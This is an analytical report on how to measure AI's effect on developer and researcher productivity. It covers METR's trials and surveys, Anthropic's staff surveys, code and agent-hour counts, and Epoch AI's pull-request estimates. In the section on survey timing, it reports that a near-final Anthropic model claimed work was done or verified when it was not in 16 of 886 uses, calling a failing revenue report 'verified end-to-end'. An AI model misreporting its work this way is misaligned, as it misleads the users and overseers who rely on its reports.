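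METR (2026) thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this mostly on conversations with participants and calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

### Which way the errors point

The main problem was that more developers than before refused to join or stay in the trial if they had to do half their tasks without AI. The trial therefore lost the people who expected the most from AI. If they were right about how much it helped them, the measured speedup is too low. The first trial is a reason for some caution about that, since it showed that people who expect a large gain don't always get one.

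Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Leaving out such tasks probably also makes the estimated speedup too low, possibly by a lot. If a developer submits ten tasks that each take two hours by hand and 1.6 hours with AI, the speedup is 1.25x. Adding one withheld task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI brings the total to 40 hours by hand and 18 with AI, a speedup of 2.2x.

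How much time saving the trial missed depends on what the developer would have done without AI. If they would have spent 20 hours on the withheld task, it belongs among their old tasks, and the trial missed a large saving. If they would never have started it, it is probably a Cadillac task, and their speedup on old tasks is still 1.25x.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Lower pay gives people less reason to put up with working without AI, so it probably made both kinds of selection worse and pushed the estimate down further. The cut also makes the two trials harder to compare, because some of the people who refused in late 2025 might have accepted at the old rate. The refusals are therefore not a reliable measure of how much more useful AI had become.

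Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the tasks that would have taken longest by hand, the remaining times without AI would be too short, and the measured speedup would again be too small.

Task time is harder to measure with parallel agents, because a developer might start an agent on one task and work on something else while it runs. Counting the whole period towards the first task overstates its time with AI and so understates the speedup. If developers count only the minutes spent typing prompts, they may leave out the time lost switching between tasks, which makes the speedup look too high. The first error seems more likely for people who are used to noting when they start and stop, but METR doesn't say which was more common.

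Some participants also told METR that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. This could bias the result in either direction, depending on which version was better.

METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound but can't say how far below the truth it is. An outside analyst used METR's published data to estimate how much the speedup varied between tasks and developers. Overall, AI cut the time by about 6%, a speedup of 1.06x. It cut the time by 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The analyst chose the one-hour threshold partly because it made this difference larger. For the developer who gained most, the estimated cut was 25%, a speedup of 1.33x.

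The same analyst then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the best cases in the data. That raised the overall estimate to a 20% cut in time, or a 1.25x speedup. This estimate is rough, because the missing developers and tasks may have been unlike any that took part.

We can also run the calculation backwards to find how large the speedup on the missing work would have to be for everything together to reach 2x. Suppose the missing work would have taken as long by hand as all the work in the trial. The trial's work took 94% as long with AI as it would have by hand, so the missing work would have to take just 6% as long, an average speedup of about 17x. Single tasks may reach that, and the developer who mentioned two hours against 20 was claiming 10x. But a 17x average over half of all the work that experienced developers did in late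 2025 is hard to believe. The trial can't rule out 2x for the keenest users, but it makes 2x on old tasks look unlikely for the whole group.

### Designs that could still work

Asking people for less time and paying them more is one way to get them to work without AI, which is why METR suggests shorter, more intense experiments. A person who won't give up AI for half their tasks over several months might give it up for a day. But a one-day trial can't measure slower effects, such as the time people need to learn a new tool or the trouble they have later with code they didn't write.

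Two small trials suggest that those later effects matter. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a simple web game. Half had an agent that edited their code. The other half had a chatbot that gave only short generic snippets, so those students had to write the code themselves. The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they then scored much lower on questions about their own code. When everyone had to extend the game without the agent, the students who had used it did only slightly better than the others, and that advantage came from starting with better code. A trial that stopped after the first task would have recorded only the gain. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model at publication, so the effect sizes are out of date.

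Anthropic's trial of 52 engineers learning a new programming library had a similar result. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* reports that engineers with AI finished only marginally faster and averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it.

Balepur and colleagues used the restricted chatbot because a ban on AI is hard to enforce, and participants in other studies had secretly used ChatGPT. A restricted chatbot still gives some help, so this kind of comparison probably understates the difference between an agent and no AI.

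Experimenters can also give everyone the same task, so that nobody can hold back the tasks that suit AI best. But such a trial lacks the main strength of METR's first one, where developers worked on their own projects with years of background knowledge. The result also depends heavily on which task the experimenter picks.

METR took this approach in November 2026, when it compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 on the fine-tuning script. The comparison is the closest thing so far to a trial of research work with 2026 tools. Nobody had to work without AI, which makes recruitment easier but removes the baseline most people want. If Opus 4.6 users were already working 1.5x as fast on this task as they would without AI, the further 1.8x would put Fable 5 users at about 2.7x, but the 1.5x is a supposition because the trial had no group without AI.

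The choice of task probably helped the newer model too, because an agent can measure a script's running time after every attempt and keep trying until it falls. A person deciding whether an experiment has answered the right question has no comparable measurement to go by. METR also presents the work as a pilot of the method, so the 1.8x is an early estimate.

The remaining option is to randomise people instead of tasks, so that each person may use AI on all their tasks or on none. Participants then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, and how they divide their hours between parallel jobs matters less, because the experimenter can compare their total output. But people who refuse to do half their tasks without AI are even less likely to agree to do all of them without it.

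Randomising people instead of tasks also requires far more participants, because the large differences between fast and slow programmers add noise. METR avoided most of this noise by randomising tasks, which let it compare each developer's work with AI to the same developer's work without it. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, which gave a random selection of their developers an early tool that completed lines of code. Those developers finished 26% more tasks, but even with 4,867 people in the trials, the standard error was about 10 percentage points, which puts the 95% interval at roughly 6% to 46%. The companies ran these trials when working without AI was still normal, whereas today they would have to take tools away from people who already rely on them.

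In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) registered a one-day Stanford trial that randomly assigned employees of a large IT company based in India to a strong set of AI models, a weak set or no AI. The company removed employees' access to AI without warning, and each person learned their assignment only on logging in. The researchers assigned 6,806 employees and expected about 5,000 to attend. Each had seven hours for a fixed set of 14 programming tasks in an internal application whose code has never been online. Their work was graded with hidden tests.

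The registration, last updated in August 2026, gives the plan but no results. The trial's size should allow much narrower intervals than METR's. But it will measure ordinary programming in unfamiliar code, which isn't research and is where METR's first trial suggests AI will help most. The outcome is the share of points earned in a fixed time, and earning twice as many points isn't the same as working twice as fast, because the last tasks a person attempts may be much harder than the first. The researchers also removed every task that the strongest model could solve at the first attempt. This excludes work that a person could have handed over to AI completely, so the trial may understate the gain on an ordinary day's work.

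## Reading what researchers and companies say about their own speed

METR's second trial lost many of the people who rely on AI most, because they wouldn't work without it. Surveys can include them and are easy to repeat with each new model, so many of the speedups people quote for 2026 tools come from asking users. But respondents have to imagine a month of work without AI, and the developers in METR's early-2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

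### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. They had been programming for 12 years on average but had used coding agents for only seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

METR found its survey participants through GitHub, university and conference directories, its staff's professional contacts and the social network X. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, while its own staff and their contacts responded far more often. It paid about 70% of the participants, on average $200 each. With a response rate that low, the people who ignored the email could have had quite different experiences from those who answered. METR suspects that people who finish such a survey have thought about the topic more than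 most, or hold unusual views on AI. That could bias the results in either direction, and a larger sample recruited the same way would have the same problem.

METR asked about value in three ways. It asked how many months the person would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's, so an answer of two months means a value gain of 2x. It asked how many copies of the person, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. It also asked what fraction of the value the person would have delivered without AI, so an answer of one half also means 2x. To measure speed, METR separately asked how much longer the person's current tasks would take without AI, which is the speedup on new tasks.

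The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x, which was lower than the median speedup of 3x, as expected. However, METR had thought Cadillac tasks would make the gap wider.

Less reassuringly, the questions about months and fractions should have produced nearly the same result, but the answers differed noticeably. The question about copies is close to the parallel multiplier, so METR expected it to produce larger numbers than the question about months, but it didn't clearly do so. Many respondents were probably turning a general impression into a number each time. Their answers to the different questions correlated moderately, but someone who overestimates AI's help will tend to do so on all of them.

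METR also asked about other years, using the wording that gave a median of 2x for March 2026. The median retrospective estimate for March 2025 was 1.3x, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5x.

The 1.3x agrees with earlier self-reports. Developers in METR's first trial, which centred on the same month, believed AI had sped them up by about that much, but the trial measured 0.84x, a slowdown. METR knows of no other study that collected both beliefs and measurements from the same people. The survey's respondents did different work, so 1.3x may have been right for them, but its agreement with earlier beliefs isn't evidence that it was.

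The respondents' forecast for 2027 is modest. They estimated that their value gain had grown by about half in the year to March 2026, and they expected it to grow by another quarter the following year. They answered before the general release of Fable 5 in June 2026, so they may expect more now. Still, a funder who plans on 3x for spring 2027 is assuming more than the typical heavy user of AI expected a year earlier.

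### The lowest answers and the highest

METR's own employees reported smaller value gains than any other group it surveyed. METR suggests that their estimates may be more accurate because they know about the gap between belief and measurement in the first trial and corrected for it, though they may have overcorrected. It also suggests that their work may include fewer tasks that AI speeds up, or that they may have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI adds a lot of value. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, but the survey can't show which is right because nobody measured the staff's real gain.

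Most of these explanations give a safety team reason to take the low answers from METR's staff seriously. METR's staff build and run evaluations. If that work explains their low answers, those answers are a better guide to evaluation work than the overall median is. If they corrected for a real bias, the overall median is too high for everyone else. A safety team would have reason to set their answers aside only if they overcorrected.

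METR looked closely at the seven people who had put their gain at 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. For two of them, it could inspect public results of the work they had done with AI. METR is confident that both overstated their gain, because it could see no enormous increase in value from outside. Two others described agents doing things that METR doubts the agents of the time could do. One did seem to have agents producing an impressive quantity of work, though METR thinks the quantity had grown more than the value. The last two gave too little detail to judge.

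METR admits that this reading was informal and left plenty of room for its own bias. The reading is also weak evidence about the typical answer, since the largest claims are the most likely to contain mistakes, and seven people barely affect the median of a group of 349. But when a single researcher is said to have a 10x gain, it is worth asking to see what that researcher has produced.

As another check, METR asked people how much pay they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary. METR considers this broadly consistent with the reported gains but weak evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed each person's salary from their employer and location, and some respondents offered more than their whole estimated pay. Employees are also the wrong people to ask, because most of the value of their faster work goes to their employers.

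People who used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at startups reported larger gains. They may have learned to get more out of the tools, but it is equally possible that people who believe in the tools use them more.

### Anthropic's figures, from 1.5x to 4x

Anthropic has asked its staff similar questions several times, and their estimates have risen quickly. The second result below comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. A system card is the report a company publishes on a new model's abilities and risks.

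| When | Who answered | AI tools | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 staff | Claude models of the time | About 1.5x |
| By February 2026 | 16 staff | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3x to 8x, median 2x, mean 2.5x |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff | Claude Mythos Preview | Median about 4x |

Better models probably account for part of the rise. But each survey had a different set of respondents, and nothing shows that they all answered the same question. The survey of 16 people is also too small to be strong evidence. Their reported gains ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. If only one person answered 700%, the mean for the other fifteen was about 115%, so that answer raised the average from 2.2x to 2.5x.

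However, the typical respondent believed in a gain of roughly 4x, so a few enthusiasts can't explain the figure. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reported the result as a geometric mean of about 4x, with a wide spread of answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave the median, which was also about 4x.

A company's staff may overstate what its product can do, but internal surveys can also understate it, as METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found for the 16-person survey. The question METR criticised was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it, rather than how much it speeds up research.

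Respondents knew that their answers would help decide whether the model had crossed a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The question appeared in a table with a label about abilities that Anthropic did not expect to see. The lowest available answer was any chance below 50%. Anthropic sent follow-up messages only to the five people who had initially given a different answer. Afterwards, fifteen of the sixteen respondents put the chance below 50%, and one never directly answered. METR had no reason to think the messages put strong pressure on anyone, but it expects such a procedure to make a model look less capable than it is.

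Anthropic asked 18 people the same kind of question about Mythos Preview for the system card that reports the 4x figure. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Both results can be right, since people may get much more done with a system that they still have to direct and check. Together, they rule out reading 4x as three extra colleagues for every researcher.

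The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic also released to the public as Fable 5, gives no new figure from staff. Anthropic says it measures acceleration internally but finds it hard to be open about the measurements for competitive reasons. It describes AI's help as "substantial in specific, well-scoped tasks" and concentrated in carrying out engineering, with less effect on research judgement. Other laboratories offer little to compare this with. The earlier surveys that METR listed as most like its own all came from Anthropic or METR.

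### Greenblatt's objection to 4x

When Anthropic first reported the 4x productivity figure, it gave neither the wording of the question nor a definition of productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* starts by reading the figure literally, as a serial speedup. On that reading, AI would be worth as much as having all of Anthropic's technical staff work four times faster at everything.

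Ryan Greenblatt thinks this very unlikely. He estimated, with low confidence, a serial speedup of about 1.55x for all work and 1.75x for research engineering. The engineering figure was only slightly above the 1.6x that Redwood Research had published before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Redwood's figure had risen from 1.4x at the start of 2026.

The low estimates are based on AI helping much more with some tasks than with others. Greenblatt believes that people now need only a third to a tenth of the time for many specific tasks, but that other tasks have changed much less and still take up part of the week. Greenblatt also thinks that Anthropic employees who have considered the question in some detail would estimate a speedup closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

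That last point is the most useful because it is about people who have used the model, but it is one outsider's impression of what they would say. Neither side has measured anything, though Greenblatt has thought harder about what the number should mean and the 130 respondents know their own work better.

The disagreement affects forecasts. If Greenblatt came to believe in a 4x serial speedup, Greenblatt's median estimate of the time until AI could take over coding would drop from four years to about 1.3. Greenblatt was therefore unhappy that this survey was nearly the only direct public evidence about the model's effect.

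Anthropic has since described the survey's method in the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it expects the true gain in March was "somewhat lower" than 4x, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or about what the question meant, and because METR had shown that developers can overestimate AI's help. It still finds the overall claim plausible, and says that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI. A true figure of 3x would fit this description, but 1.55x would fit it poorly, so the two sides still disagree.

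### How much of the dispute is about definitions

The disagreement could come entirely from different definitions. Greenblatt estimated that AI speeds up people's current work by 3x to 20x, a range that includes 4x. If the 130 respondents compared how long their current tasks take with and without AI, their 4x and Greenblatt's 1.55x could both be right. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys do make this comparison.

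The question's wording counts against this. According to Anthropic, respondents estimated how much more they produced "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". Anthropic was trying to ask about old tasks and exclude those people took on only because of AI. If respondents answered as asked, and about their whole job, the definitions make the 4x harder to defend. The value gain is normally at least as large as the speedup on old tasks, so it would be at least 4x, and so would the serial speedup. Greenblatt and the respondents would then disagree about the facts.

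An intermediate reading is that "projects" may have made people think of experiments and code, and forget the meetings, reading and planning around them. Suppose the work they had in mind took 47% of their week before AI, and AI made it four times as fast but changed nothing else. The old week's work would then take 0.53 + 0.47 ÷ 4 = 0.65 of the time, a speedup of about 1.55x on old tasks. If the work they had in mind took 80% of the week, the speedup would be 2.5x. So the 4x and the 1.55x are compatible if the respondents were describing about half of their job, but nobody has published the share they had in mind.

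The phrase "kinds of projects" is also loose. A researcher who would have studied hallucination without an agent may still spend much of the project on extra plots and dashboards that are only worth making with one. All of that work would count as output on a project of the right kind.

METR's survey gives a rough idea of how much definitions matter, because the same people answered both kinds of question. Their median speedup of 3x was between 1.5 and 2.1 times their median value gain. If Anthropic's staff answered the question behind the 4x figure as METR's respondents answered the one about speed, dividing 4x by the same ratios gives a value gain of about 1.9x to 2.7x. That range is much closer to 1.55x but still above it. The remaining gap could come from optimism among the staff, excessive caution from Greenblatt, or a real difference between Anthropic's researchers and METR's respondents,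 who mostly had weaker models.

Speedup figures can easily mislead when people quote them without saying what they measure. In February 2026, the same month Anthropic published the 2x median for Opus 4.6, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models gave perhaps a 15–20% total speedup. Amodei was apparently talking about the company's overall progress, which depends on more than how fast its staff work, so the two figures may both be right even though they seem to conflict.

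For planning, the 4x figure is best treated as a typical researcher's impression of the work that Mythos Preview helped with. It is a poor estimate of how much more a whole safety team would achieve, particularly outside Anthropic, where few researchers had a model that strong before June.

### Asking better questions

Small changes in a question change which quantity people estimate. A team that wants to survey itself should choose the quantity first.

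| Question | What the answer estimates |
|---|---|
| How much more productive are you with AI? | Whatever each person takes "productive" to mean |
| How long would last month's tasks have taken you without AI? | Speedup on new tasks |
| How long would you have needed without AI to deliver work of equal value? | Value gain |
| How many people like you, without AI, would it take to replace you? | Parallel multiplier |
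| How much faster would you have to work at everything to do as well without AI? | Serial speedup |

For most purposes, the question about equal value is the best one to start with. It lets people leave out work they would never have done by hand, such as building a dashboard, and count valuable work they could not have done at all without AI. METR defined value as what the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable. A safety team can be more concrete and ask about finished evaluations, or about findings that changed what the team did next. Value is harder to picture than time, so some people will answer the question about speed instead. Asking both questions helps reveal this. If someone answers 4x to both, it is worth asking whether AI has really changed nothing about what they choose to do.

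METR also recommends asking managers, or staff whose job is to study productivity. They decide whether AI tools are worth the money, so they have had to think about what the company gets in return. They also see what a team delivers without feeling the pleasure of easier work themselves. But a manager who argued for the AI budget has a reason to think it was well spent. Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who understand the different definitions in detail, even if they are unrepresentative. Such employees would misunderstand the question less often, but they could still share their colleagues' optimism.

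A survey form should be short and neutral. Many people told METR that its survey was tiring, and about two thirds of the responses triggered at least one of its warnings for poor data. By far the most common problem was a breakdown of working time that couldn't be right. METR removed only the 10 worst of 359 responses, which changed few of its main results. In its review of Anthropic's survey, METR asked for a larger sample, wording that doesn't hint at the expected answer, a way to give very low probabilities, and a description of how long each person had used the model and with what access. Anyone who follows up on surprising answers should also follow up on unsurprising ones.

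Timing also affects the answers. People who have just received a new model think first of the tasks it has sped up. They have not yet run into the next bottleneck or found all the model's mistakes. Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 and found 16 in which the model had reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one, it told a user that a rebuilt revenue report was "verified end-to-end", but the report failed as soon as the user ran it. Someone surveyed after receiving the report but before running it would have counted the time as saved. It is better to ask about work from a month or two ago that other people have since used.

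METR wants to repeat its survey with the same people. This would avoid one of the main doubts about Anthropic's series, where a change in respondents could look like a change in speed. METR could also compare the 2.5x that people forecast for March 2027 with what they report then. But agreement would only show that people can predict their own impressions, so at least some of the answers need to be checked against evidence other than self-reports.

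One way is to attach real consequences to the answer. METR suggests asking people what payment they would accept to lose their AI tools for a month, then taking the tools away from some of them. Respondents who know this might happen have a reason to name a realistic price. METR also suggests asking employers, who receive most of the benefit, and asking about other useful tools for comparison. A company would have to accept a month of slower work from some of its staff, and people who depend on agents may refuse, as they did in the second trial.

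An easier way is to investigate specific claims. In the first weeks of Mythos Preview's internal use, staff credited it with making several major research contributions on its own. Anthropic looked into each claim and found the contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it investigated only the positive claims, so it would have missed any contributions that staff underrated.

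A safety team could do the same on a small scale. At the start of a quarter, each researcher writes down the results they hope to have by the end and estimates how long each would take without AI. At the end, a colleague who didn't do the work checks which results exist and whether they hold up. One quarter will prove little, because research is unpredictable and a single failed idea can use up the time saved by months of faster coding. But a team that believes AI has tripled the value of its work has good reason to doubt that estimate if, after a year, it has produced about as many sound evaluations as in the year before.

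## Reading counts of code, experiments and agent hours

Records of merged code, experiments and agent running time don't depend on anyone's memory or optimism. Laboratories already keep these records, which include the heavy AI users who wouldn't join METR's second trial. But the records mostly count what goes into research. In a note on a new way to score research agents, METR (2026) separates this kind of evidence from evidence about results, such as how fast new models improve. It adds that reports of AI's contributions are biased towards successes.

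### Anthropic's 80% and 8x

Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged. By May 2026 it wrote over 80%. That figure is probably low, because it counts only merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and the tracing has gaps. Some of the remaining lines also come from automatic generators, so people may write well under 20% of the code by hand. Even so, that share wouldn't show how much faster they work.

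The 8x figure compares lines of code merged per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 with the years 2021–2024. Output per person was flat for those four years and began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. It reached 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter, and 8 times in the one after that. Such a sharp change is hard to explain without AI. Anthropic also says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so they had no obvious reason to pad their work.

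However, Anthropic warns that 8x is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity and not quality. The choice of unit also matters. *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* reports that Anthropic's engineers merged 67% more pull requests per day as they adopted the tool, at a time when 70–90% of the company's code was written with its help. That count covers a different period from the 8x, so the two don't contradict each other. But a pull request can hold ten lines or ten thousand, and someone who saw only the 67% would think AI had done far less for Anthropic than someone who saw only the 8x.

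*How employment is changing at Anthropic*, by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (October 2026), provides better evidence on quality. It followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. According to a Korean summary of the work, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), the study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters added much more code afterwards, and engineers deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code.

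This makes it unlikely that most of the extra code was broken. But Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that the engineers didn't adopt agents at random times. An engineer might start using agents at the beginning of a project that needs a lot of code anyway. The code's survival is also weak evidence that it was useful, because people don't usually bother to delete unused code, such as a dashboard that nobody opens.

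Some of the extra work is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned someone to it for that long, so the benefit is the harm avoided by reducing those errors, which a count of lines of code doesn't measure.

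### Agent hours and what they leave out

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, its agents had run for fewer total hours than its people worked. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that the ratio amounts to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. This total adds together the hours of agents running in parallel, including those that other agents start.

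*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of "research output" for every day that people work. But the figure measures how long agents run, which is easy to mistake for output. A researcher who keeps three agents running all day adds three agent-workdays even if two of them get stuck in the first hour. The figure can also understate output, since an agent that works much faster than a person may finish a week's work in one agent-workday.

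Anthropic's figures for the same month are higher. Staff ran six hours of interactive agents for every hour they worked themselves, and in the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1. Anthropic's ratio covers interactive agents that employees started themselves, while OpenAI includes agents started by other agents and says its data miss some usage. The figures therefore don't show that Anthropic's researchers get six times as much help as OpenAI's.

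Anthropic's agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person to respond. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A safety team could double its agent hours by leaving more sessions open without learning anything new.

Agent hours are more useful as a sign of adoption. Their rise at OpenAI fits the company's report that the median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026 but daily by mid-August. Agent hours are also a reminder of the human work that the count omits. The share of work that Anthropic's staff spent on managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, and even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*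 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Anthropic had already found in June that human code review had become a bottleneck.

OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, at the prices it charges outside customers. An outside safety group paying those prices would spend about $150,000 per researcher over 250 working days at the median rate, and $1.75 million at the higher one. If an outside group chose to spend $600 a day from a fixed budget, that would be stronger evidence of agents' value than OpenAI's spending is, because OpenAI's researchers don't pay these bills from their own grants.

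Willison (2026), a software developer, reads the chart as showing median spending near zero in February, about $150 a day in June and about $600 a day by late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July came when staff got the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If that model cost more per word of output, some of the rise reflects a higher price rather than more work.

### More experiments, with help

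In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. This count is a closer measure of research than lines of code, and it rose along with the use of OpenAI's Codex agent. But OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly. If each researcher had twice as many chips and ran twice as many experiments of the same size, the chips alone could explain the rise. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of Codex from that of the added computing power.

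A safety team that works on small models, like the one in the GPT-2 project described earlier, is rarely limited by chips, so a rise in its experiments would be better evidence that agents had helped. The team would still have to ask what the experiments were for, because an agent can run the same test with forty settings simply because that is easy, when a researcher working by hand would have picked the three most informative.

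OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty, where difficulty means how long a person would need. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. (Kahn describes these as tasks that took the agents four to eight hours, which is a different thing.)

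The interventions show that agents often still need steering on work that would fill a person's day, but not how much time the steering takes. Suppose a task would take a researcher six hours by hand. If she spends one hour on instructions, corrections and checks, the speedup is 6x, and if she spends four hours, it is 1.5x. OpenAI's figure would count both as successes with an intervention. It also leaves out failed tasks, which can waste hours, and tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. Undetermined outcomes are probably common in open-ended research, because it may take weeks to find out whether a result was right.

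Some less prominent figures in OpenAI's report may be better evidence. Several teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The number of posts in a main technical support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. More reliable infrastructure could also explain these declines. Still, an agent can't inflate these figures by producing more output, because they track existing work that people no longer have to do. They also reflect time saved by the colleagues who used to help, which a survey of researchers could miss.

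Anthropic has tried to measure more than code. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research and development that AI performs. According to a Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and other internal documents from July 2026 and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated that kind of task on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work (level 4), up from less than 1% in February, but it did none of the work entirely on its own.

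This index improves on counting lines because it includes deciding and analysing as well as coding. But the ratings of Claude come from Claude itself, and people chose the tasks when they already had AI. The 26% figure also doesn't imply a large speedup. Even if that work had filled 26% of people's time before AI and now took none, the remaining work would still take 74% of the original total time, so the speedup on the old tasks would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35x. Any larger gain would have to come from AI's help with the remaining work.

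### A day's code measured in human hours

Epoch AI tried to turn counts of code into a measure closer to the amount of work done. It studied the public repository where OpenAI's engineers develop their own coding agent, Codex. About 500 accounts contributed 7,524 merged pull requests between April 2025 and June 2026. Epoch AI focused on 41 core contributors with permission to change the repository directly.

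Three language models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) estimated how many hours an experienced engineer who knew the code would need to produce each pull request without AI. Each model received the description, the messages attached to the changes and a sample of the code, with instructions to judge difficulty as well as length, since a 500-line renaming might take minutes and 60 subtle lines might take a day. Epoch AI took the median of the three estimates, divided those hours evenly over the days on which the contributor had saved changes, and then added up each person's hours for each day.

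| Quarter | Days with merged work | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The first and last quarters are incomplete. Nobody can do 24 hours of work in a working day, so the last column should include only days when AI made a large difference. The share fell after the first quarter, but that quarter had only 101 days. The increase from 1.0% at the end of 2025 to 8.2% is too large to be chance, even though Epoch AI's confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they treat each day as independent. The work is also uneven. On three quarters of the days in the latest quarter, the merged work came to less than 12 hours.

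Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently. Suppose an engineer merges a change that would take 30 hours by hand, but a six-hour version would have served almost as well. Without AI, she would have written the six-hour version. The judges still estimate 30 hours, because they are instructed to assess the exact change she merged. This is the problem of Cadillac tasks again, and better judges wouldn't solve it.

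The upper bound also depends on the accuracy of the models' estimates. The three models nearly always agreed on which pull requests were bigger, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but on the typical pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If all three overestimate, the true upper bound is lower, and if all three underestimate, the published figures may not be an upper bound. Epoch AI adapted the method from a study in which METR (2026) used full records of its staff's sessions with agents. METR checked its models' estimates against people's own, but that check doesn't apply to Epoch AI's estimates because its models were given only the resulting changes.

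Dividing hours between days introduces another error. An engineer who works ten hours a day for three days without AI, but saves the work only once, at the end, will appear to have done 30 hours of work in one day. This may explain the few such days in 2025. It would explain the later rise only if people had begun saving their work less often, and they had no obvious reason to. The trend is therefore better evidence than any single quarter's level, and it supports the claim that AI's help with software engineering grew in early 2026. It is weaker evidence about research, because the contributors were building a product.

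### From 8x the code to a faster researcher

Kwa uses a simple economic model to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be for them to produce eight times as much code. The model divides research into code and everything else, including thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. Its simplest version, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, is:

research output = (amount of code)^β × (amount of other work)^(1 − β)

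If AI multiplies the amount of code by M and doesn't change the amount of other work, research output is multiplied by M^β, where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa takes β to be 0.5, roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked. This gives the same square-root formula that METR used for the engineer with documents and pull requests. With M = 8, the serial speedup is √8, or 2.83x.

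Extra code may not be worth much if nobody has more time to think about it. In economic terms, code and other work may be complements, where more of one is worth little without more of the other. Or they may be substitutes, if running more experiments can make up for thinking less about each one. Kwa varies the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes, and the result changes surprisingly little.

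| Relation between code and other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| Simplest model (σ = 1) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
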